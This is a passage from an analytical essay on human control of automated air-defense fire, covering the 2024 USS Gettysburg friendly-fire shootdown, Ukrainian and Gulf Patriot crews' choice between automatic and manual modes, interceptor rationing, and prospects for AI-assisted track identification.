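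The Aviationist also wrote that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. That conflicts with its own list of malfunctions and with the findings TWZ quotes, in which investigators named the faulty IFF and Link 16 data among the circumstances.

### The two shots

At 23:25 universal time on 21 December (22 December in the Red Sea), Gettysburg launched an SM-2 at an F/A-18F that had been refueling other aircraft. The two airmen first thought the missile was aimed at a drone. They ejected when it turned toward them, and the missile destroyed their jet.

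About a minute later the ship launched a second missile at another F/A-18F, whose crew had just watched the first one explode. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet before hitting the water. The Washington Times (2025) reports that this missile deactivated before impact, but the published accounts don't report anyone on the ship ordering an abort. The ship's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire at it.

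Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Around the same time, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what the group had been treating as a missile. Yet the officer supervising the battle for the strike group gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Seck. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators concluded the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. That would have been difficult, because he had only about a minute after the first launch. An order during the next few minutes would have come too late for the second jet but could have protected the third.

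### Who decided to fire

Investigators held Gettysburg's captain responsible for the decision to fire. They called it "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him, although they accepted that other people's earlier decisions had limited his options. He had lost situational awareness, and his team couldn't help him regain it. News accounts identify him as Captain Justin Hodges, whom the Navy replaced in January 2025. Some accounts call this a dismissal, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour. The released report doesn't name him or mention any punishment.

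The public accounts mention no automatic setting. The investigators repeatedly refer to the captain's decision to shoot, and the crew targeted a third aircraft but did not fire on it. Both facts suggest that a person ordered each launch. But the Navy redacted much of the report, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) describes the Gettysburg investigation as the most heavily redacted of the four the Navy released. Auto-Special is therefore unlikely, but the public evidence can't rule it out or show which of the other levels the crew was using.

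The news accounts of the Gettysburg report don't give the height or speed of the two F/A-18s, so it is also impossible to work out whether a narrow doctrine statement would have spared them.

The crew trusted the equipment too much even with a person in the loop. According to Breaking Defense, investigators faulted sailors at several levels for relying on the accuracy of the ship's technology and for not speaking up about warning signs. Gettysburg's equipment, unlike the computers on Vincennes, gave the crew a poor picture, which they failed to question.

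Investigators found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the mistake, so lack of time only partly explains it. Someone who knew the return plan could have recognized the jets well before they came near the ship. But the captain, who believed that a cruise missile was approaching, may have felt that he had only seconds.

Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary published before the investigation, claims that an operator on Gettysburg identified the jet correctly, but that he sent his report by pressing a button instead of speaking and it got stuck in the computer system. The published findings don't confirm this.

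### What the shootdown does to the safety record

The 30-year record that Scharre reported in 2018 lasted another six years. Unlike the earlier mistake, Gettysburg's killed no one, but in both cases a captain fired at a friendly or civilian aircraft that his crew had mistaken for an attacker.

The earlier record now looks less impressive. If Clark was right about Mason, crews had hardly used the SM-2 against its intended targets before 2016, so they had few chances to make a mistake in combat. The first known shootdown of a friendly aircraft came 14 months after they began firing regularly.

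However, the Aegis error rate is probably still much lower than Patriot's in 2003, when two of the 11 American engagements were mistakes. A chart in the Navy's investigation shows more than 200 attempted Houthi attacks on Navy forces since October 2023. If Aegis crews fired at about 200 real weapons, Gettysburg's two mistaken engagements would be about 1 percent of the total. This estimate is rough because some attacks needed no response and ships also fired at weapons aimed at merchant vessels.

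Carney's record supports the same conclusion. If its crew had run the same risk per engagement as the Patriot crews of 2003, the chance of completing 51 engagements without a mistake would have been

(9/11)⁵¹ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 28,000. The published accounts report no mistaken engagement by Carney. But many of its targets were drones, which give a crew more time than a ballistic missile does, and it may have had fewer friendly jets flying toward it than Gettysburg did. The comparison is good evidence that Aegis crews in the Red Sea made fewer errors per shot. It can't show whether the equipment, the training or the situation deserves the credit.

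The Navy treated the shootdown as a wider problem than one captain's failure. Officials told TWZ that the IFF problem also affected ships other than cruisers, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. The tactics center led 15 changes to training. It also tries to place air warfare officers with air defense ships earlier, so that they know the crew before deploying, according to Naval Aviation News' *Enhancing Naval Combat Readiness*. That addresses one of the more obvious causes, since an officer who knows the air wing's plans can tell the captain that jets are due back.

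### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed on 8 April. The destroyer USS Spruance shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its deployment, according to *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026). That is fewer than Carney's total, but Spruance's crew had to divide their attention because they were also launching dozens of cruise missiles at Iran and enforcing a blockade.

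On 7 May, after the ceasefire began, Iranian forces attacked USS Truxtun, USS Rafael Peralta and USS Mason with missiles, drones and small boats as the three destroyers passed through the Strait of Hormuz. Schuler (2026) reports in *U.S. Confirms Iranian Attack on U.S. Navy Destroyers in Strait of Hormuz* that, according to US Central Command, nothing hit the ships. This was close to the situation that worried Montgomery, in which a ship is attacked while peacetime restraint still partly applies. Unlike her fictional destroyer, these ships had plenty of warning. Iran had threatened to respond to American operations in the strait, and two destroyers had come through an Iranian barrage there a few days earlier, so a captain could have activated his statements before entering.

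It isn't public whether any captain did so. The accounts of these attacks don't include the automation settings or how long crews had to decide.

Iran's claims are no more reliable as evidence of how well the defenses worked. In June its military said it had fired warning missiles at two destroyers, which Central Command denied. In September Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit two destroyers with ballistic missiles, according to Naval Today's *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers* (2026). Without independent confirmation, the claimed hits shouldn't count as a known failure of Aegis.

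### AI that advises the crew

The Navy's recent experience has also shaped what people want from artificial intelligence on ships. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* (July 2026), Babick sets out requirements from the viewpoint of an executive officer, a ship's second-in-command. He dismisses contractors' promises of "machine-speed targeting" as largely irrelevant to the job.

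Babick wants tools that spot recurring equipment faults, summarize logs and find the right procedure in an emergency. They should run on the ship's own computers, because a satellite link may fail or reveal the ship's position. They should also show the reasons for a recommendation and how confident the software is, so that sailors can disagree. He worries that crews will trust such tools too little to use them, or so much that they stop thinking.

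Babick presents these AI tools as a way to advise trained sailors, not to replace their judgment. None of the uses he describes involves writing doctrine statements or deciding when to fire. His article is one writer's proposal and doesn't establish what the Navy will buy or what most officers want.

Even so, a tool limited to maintenance could affect a decision to shoot. Gettysburg's sailors had seen the IFF equipment fail repeatedly, but the watch on duty didn't know it was failing that night. Software that detected the pattern in the ship's logs and alerted each new watch might have led the captain to doubt the unknown tracks. But it would have needed accurate logs, and on Gettysburg the faults often went unreported.

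## Patriot crews in Ukraine and the Gulf, 2023 to 2026

Ukrainian Patriot crews have said more publicly about their settings than Aegis captains have. Ukraine received its first batteries in the spring of 2023, a little over a year after Russia's full-scale invasion. Its officers have since described letting the software fire automatically, then returning to manual firing to save missiles. American and Gulf crews fired far more Patriot missiles in a much shorter time after the war with Iran began in February 2026, but there is much less public information about which mode they used.

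### What Ukrainian crews have said about their modes

Officials rarely say which mode a Patriot battery used in a particular engagement. The clearest statement concerns the night of 16 May 2023, when Russia attacked Kyiv with ballistic missiles, including the air-launched Kinzhal. The next day Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, explained that a Patriot command post can work in manual, semi-automatic or automatic mode. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *It's impossible to destroy Patriot air defense system* (2023), he said automatic mode had allowed the battery to shoot down targets that night without human intervention.

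Ihnat didn't explain how manual mode differs from semi-automatic, and American accounts usually describe only two engagement modes. In both manual and semi-automatic mode, though, a person has to act before the battery fires.

Colonel Serhiy Yaremenko, who commanded the brigade, described people playing a larger part in the same battle. According to Babel's summary of his remarks, 16 ballistic targets arrived almost together from different directions, most of them aimed at the Patriot battery. He said his soldiers divided the targets by sector and destroyed them at minimum range. He didn't mention an engagement mode. Both accounts could be true if the crew pointed the radar and assigned the sectors, then left the launches to the software. A Russian missile damaged the battery, but the Ukrainians repaired it within days.

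A Patriot crew shot down the first Kinzhal on 4 May. Tucker (2023), in *HOW US PATRIOT DEFENCES ARE REDUCING ‘UNSTOPPABLE’ RUSSIAN MISSILES TO SHRAPNEL*, wrote that the battery's "automated systems" engaged the missile, a phrase that could describe either mode. Dmytro, an operator in that crew, said in hromadske's *10 seconds to destroy a missile* that they have at most ten seconds between receiving a warning and being ready to engage, and that turning the radar toward the threat can take up to five. Sometimes they launch as soon as the system locks on, he said, and "you've got maybe one second to think."

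An operator in semi-automatic mode who has one second to act can press the button but can hardly judge the track. Dmytro credited his success to drilling in the United States until his actions became muscle memory. The Army's inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns had criticized rote drills. But real ballistic missiles are common over Kyiv, so an operator there who acts on the system's label at once is right much more often than one in Iraq was.

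By October 2025 automatic fire seems to have been routine against ballistic missiles. Ihnat said that Patriot "operates in automatic mode when engaging ballistic missiles", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective* (2025). He was explaining that some Russian missiles now swerve as they approach, which makes it harder to calculate where an interceptor will meet them. Roaten reported in *Ukraine works with RTX, Lockheed to update Patriot air defences* that a Ukrainian defense attaché, Major General Borys Kremenetskyi, confirmed that the new trajectories had reduced the number of intercepts.

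Crews responded by firing later and by hand. Kyiv Post, summarizing an article in The Times, reported that operators facing the newer missiles often switch off automatic targeting and wait until the last possible moment. Some simple arithmetic shows why waiting could help. If a missile swerves with a sideways acceleration a, then after t seconds it is

½ × a × t²

away from where its earlier path would have taken it. At 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity, that comes to 1,500 m after ten seconds but only 375 m after five. (The acceleration is an assumption.) An interceptor corrects its course in flight, so it wouldn't miss by that much, but it has less to correct if its flight is short.

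Firing late also has disadvantages. If the shot misses, the crew has no time for another. The intercept also happens at a lower altitude, and Dmytro said that debris is safer the higher the crew destroys a missile.

### Why automatic fire can use several missiles

The other reason for leaving automatic mode was a shortage of missiles. In *How Russia is taking advantage of the Iran war to pummel Ukraine* (Lamb, 2026), Ihnat described crews using Patriot more sparingly by switching out of automatic mode, which uses too many missiles. RBC-Ukraine quotes Ivan Stupak, a former officer of Ukraine's security service who was not part of a Patriot crew, as saying in July 2026 that Patriot had launched two missiles at a target in automatic mode, and that crews had since switched to manual mode and were firing one missile per target.

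Firing two isn't a malfunction. Forces News, citing the defense analyst Jack Watling, reports that operators generally receive advice to fire two or three interceptors at a ballistic missile. If each interceptor has a chance p of destroying the target, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance that at least one of n interceptors succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 70 percent, one interceptor gives a 70 percent chance, two give 91 percent and three give 97 percent.

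Batteries can also fire more interceptors than their crews intend. According to the Army's 1987 manual, the software evaluated a track again if it detected no signs of a kill, so a damaged missile that kept falling might draw a second salvo. Two batteries with a poor link between them could also each fire at the same missile, and if each fired two pairs, they would use eight interceptors.

Ihnat went further in tv3.lt's *Ukraina apie JAV ir sąjungininkų kovą prieš Iraną*, a Lithuanian summary of a podcast. He said that in automatic mode, with an inexperienced crew, every missile on a launcher could be fired at a single target. According to CSIS, the newest launcher holds 4 PAC-2 missiles, 12 of the latest PAC-3 type or 16 of the older PAC-3s. The 1987 version of automatic mode enforced limits on missile use, so automatic fire alone would not have emptied a launcher at one target. If this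 happens now, the likelier causes are loose settings or repeated attempts at a target that the software still classifies as dangerous. Both are compatible with Ihnat's explanation that the crew is inexperienced.

Suppose a battery has 12 interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of success, and 20 ballistic missiles arrive over several nights before any resupply.

| Interceptors per target | Chance of destroying that target | Targets engaged | Missiles destroyed, on average |
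|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 12 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 91% | 6 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 99% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 12 | Almost 100% | 1 | 1.0 |

Firing a second interceptor at the same target raises the chance of intercepting it by only 21 percentage points, whereas saving that interceptor for a missile that would otherwise face no defense raises the chance of intercepting that missile by 70 points. A battery that expects to run out of interceptors therefore does better by rationing them.

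If only six missiles arrive before the resupply, though, the crew firing singly destroys 4.2 of them on average and has six interceptors left, while the crew firing pairs destroys 5.5. The crew firing singly lets through more than one extra missile to save interceptors it didn't need before the resupply. Crews usually can't know how many missiles Russia will fire next week or when the next delivery will come.

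Firing one interceptor, then a second only if the first misses, would be better than either policy. It gives the same 91 percent chance of a hit as firing a pair, but uses an average of 1.3 interceptors. However, it requires time for two flights in succession, and a crew that waits for a swerving missile to come close no longer has enough time.

It is unclear why a crew should have to leave automatic mode to fire one missile instead of two, since an operator can also order a pair. Stupak's comments suggest one reason, which is that operators now decide which targets are worth an interceptor and in what order to engage them, to avoid wasting missiles on cheap drones. The ranking software of 1987 could not account for a late delivery. Operators take on this extra work when they may already be tracking drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles at once.

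A Ukrainian unit commander told the air force in April 2026 that his crews had destroyed complex targets with one missile each, even where the firing doctrine called for two to four, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Air Force*. He didn't say how many single shots missed, so outsiders can't tell whether one interceptor succeeds 90 percent of the time or 50. Litnarovych and Frolova, in *How Ukraine Uses One Patriot Missile Per Target to Stop Russian Ballistics*, call firing single shots a high-risk tactic that a shortage of interceptors forced on crews.

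The shortage soon made the choice of mode irrelevant on some nights. A Patriot operator told CNN his unit first ran out of missiles in December 2025, and CNN filmed a launcher that had stood idle for about ten weeks, according to Politis' *CNN*. After one large attack in summer 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said his forces had intercepted only one ballistic missile because they had no interceptors, according to Michigan Public's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026).

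### The claim that Gulf crews took shelter

Much of the supply had gone to the Middle East. The United States and its allies reportedly launched more than 800 Patriot missiles in the first four days of the war with Iran, more than Ukraine had received in three years. Tel Aviv University's Moshe Dayan Center calculated that Gulf states used more PAC-3 interceptors in 72 hours than the manufacturer makes in a year.

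Ukraine sent about 200 air defense specialists to the region. One Ukrainian officer told The Times he was "astonished" by reports of as many as eight Patriot missiles being fired at one target, sometimes a drone. At $3 million each, eight interceptors cost about 340 times as much as a $70,000 drone.

That March, a more serious claim began to circulate that Gulf crews had switched Patriot to automatic and gone to a shelter. If it were true, nobody would have been on the loop to stop a mistaken engagement. The risk would also depend on which targets the crews had automated. A battery that fired automatically at drones as well as ballistic missiles would have to classify slow, low tracks in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

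The claim has two known origins, neither of them a witness. One is a Russian Telegram channel, Voyenny Obozrevatel ("Military Observer"). The Russian news site Life.ru repeated the channel's claim and added that the system could spend its whole stock on one target. The other is the Times article, which RUSI's *Lessons US and Gulf could learn from Ukraine’s air defence warriors* (2026) dates to 19 March. ipress.ua's *Україна має одну з "найскладніших систем ППО" у світі*, a detailed Ukrainian summary of the article, presents the claim as analysts' supposition about why Gulf crews used so many missiles. Kyiv Post similarly wrote that analysts "suggest" it. Nasha Niva's *Ukrainian advisors were shocked when eight Patriot missiles, totaling $25 million* presents the supposition as a finding about what crews often do.

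The claim that control stations were left unattended is unverified. None of these accounts names a battery, gives a date or quotes anyone who saw an unattended station. The Ukrainian advisers could have seen one, but the officer's quoted complaints are about wasted missiles, carelessness and radars that never moved.

Patriot can technically engage targets automatically, and crews have reason to want cover because their batteries are themselves targets. Most of the missiles in the May 2023 attack on Kyiv were heading for the Patriot battery. On 21 November 2026, an Iranian drone destroyed the radar of an American battery in Bahrain, according to Militarnyi's *Iran Destroys Patriot Radar in Bahrain, U.S. Officials Acknowledge Loss* (2026).

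But soldiers running for a bunker would prove little, because few of a battery's soldiers sit at the consoles and the launchers can fire with nobody beside them. Most of the unit should be under cover during an attack. CSIS also describes a version of the battalion's control equipment that fits into transportable cases for use at fixed sites. A crew could in principle supervise some of the fighting from inside a building, which might look from outside like abandoning the vehicles.

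Firing many interceptors doesn't prove the claim either. In September 2026 Iran fired ballistic missiles at the Muwaffaq Salti air base in Jordan. American forces fired at least three PAC-3 interceptors at each one, and some of the Iranian missiles still got through. Obozrevatel, a Ukrainian news site, wrote that Patriot had worked in "machine gun mode", but Patriot has no such setting and the phrase is a figure of speech. Three interceptors per missile is within the usual guidance, and a crew approving every shot could have fired as many.

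These comparisons come from interested parties. Ukraine needed the interceptors that the Gulf states were using, and a Russian outlet has reason to make an American weapon look wasteful. The figures for missiles fired may still be right, but they don't show whether an operator or the system's automatic mode fired them.

### Three American fighters over Kuwait

On 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters that were chasing drones. By comparison, Patriot destroyed two aircraft by mistake in 2003. A Ukrainian officer called the Kuwaiti shootdowns "clear negligence" and, according to ipress.ua, could not understand how anyone had confused a jet with a drone or where the people in charge had been looking.

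The accounts of the Times article don't identify the weapon that shot down the three jets, so they can't show what mode it was in. Kuwait operates Patriot, but "air defenses" could also mean other missiles or even fighter jets. The public evidence doesn't support the claim that a Patriot in automatic mode shot down the three jets, though a reader of Nasha Niva could easily conclude this because its account of the jets is followed by the story about unattended batteries.

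Nasha Niva adds that Ukrainian operators can tell a friendly aircraft from a drone because they work in manual mode. They need to make this distinction because Ukraine's own F-16s and Mirages fly in the same airspace. But an operator who orders each shot manually can still misidentify the target, as Gettysburg's captain did in 2024.

### The explosion in Bahrain

Early on 9 March 2026, an explosion damaged about 60 homes and injured 32 people in Mahazza, a neighborhood on the Bahraini island of Sitra. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) worked with Reuters to examine video, photographs and satellite images of the area. Their *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* concludes with "moderate-to-high confidence" that an interceptor from an American Patriot battery was passing over the neighborhood when the explosion happened. They believe the interceptor exploded at low altitude and caused most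 of the damage.

The main evidence is a video filmed about a kilometer from the launch site. It shows a steep exhaust trail left by an earlier interceptor. A second interceptor then takes off on a much lower path and disappears behind a building, and a bright flash follows 1.3 seconds later. The video ends 19 seconds after the flash, shortly before the sound would have arrived. Sound travels about 343 m per second, so the flash must have been more than 6.5 km from the camera.

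The damage fits this path. Debris struck a second spot about 120 m from the main damage, in line with the battery. The analysts thought the destruction broadly matched what a PAC-2 warhead would cause, perhaps with some unburned propellant. They considered an Iranian drone less likely because nobody had found drone debris and because the video places an interceptor there at the time of the flash.

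They attributed the battery to the United States partly because it had stood near the town of Riffa since at least August 2009, and Bahrain had no Patriots of its own before 2024. The site also resembles an American one in Qatar, with unpaved roads and no permanent buildings, whereas Bahrain's two Patriot sites have paved roads, munitions bunkers and mosques.

This is careful work, but its evidence is weakest on what caused the explosion. The video is strong evidence that an interceptor flew low in that direction, but it can't show whether the interceptor hit a drone, malfunctioned or blew up for some other reason.

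The footage can't show the engagement mode either, because a launch looks the same whether a soldier or the software ordered it. There is therefore no basis for calling the explosion a failure of automatic mode. A person at the console could perhaps have refused a low shot across a residential district, but a crew that expected a drone to come down on the same houses, or on a base beyond them, might well have fired.

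### Other sensors and AI in identifying tracks

In all of these cases, the battery's own software and crew did much of the work of identifying tracks. The US Army has been developing a network, the Integrated Battle Command System, that would spread this work more widely. A battery connected to it can complete an engagement using targeting data from other sensors instead of its own radar. According to CSIS, the Army used the network to destroy two cruise missile targets with PAC-2s in December 2019 and two more with PAC-3s in August 2020.

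A second sensor would be most useful against false tracks like the one in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown. If two radars each show a nonexistent missile one time in 100, and their errors are independent, both will show it only one time in 10,000. The improvement is smaller if the errors share a cause, such as the interference suspected in that case.

A shared picture can also spread errors. If the network labels a returning jet as a missile, every battery that relies on the network could receive the same label. An officer who asks a neighboring unit for a second opinion may get back the same information he already has, so he would need to know which sensors had detected the object.

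Passing tracks between systems also creates new ways to fail. In a February 2020 test, two PAC-3s were launched using track data from the THAAD missile defense system and missed because a software error kept their seekers from searching for the target. A second test that October succeeded.

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, also asked companies for artificial intelligence software to turn scattered sensor data into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the software would combine radar, live video, satellite images and classified intelligence reports. The unit complained that existing tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart and keeping their models of threats current.

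Patriot crews are familiar with the difficulty of separating a warhead from the debris around it and of adjusting to new Russian trajectories. Software that could make that separation might save interceptors, and software that could adapt to a new trajectory within days would spare crews some of the improvising that Ihnat described. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown concluded that Patriot's criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have. A program that could process intelligence reports might make such adjustments without a software update.

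Intelligence consists partly of expectations. If analysts expect an attack from the north, the software might more readily classify a doubtful track from that direction as a missile, and the crew would see only the label. An operator who had already heard the warning could then take the label as independent confirmation, even though both came from the same report. To have good grounds for disagreeing with the label, the operator would need to see how much of it came from radar measurements and how much from the analysts' expectations.

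The request is for tools to support decisions about space and missile threats in general, and companies had until 24 September to reply. It doesn't mean that AI will soon choose Patriot's targets. But if a battery in automatic mode accepted a label from such a tool, it could fire on a track that no person had judged at any stage.
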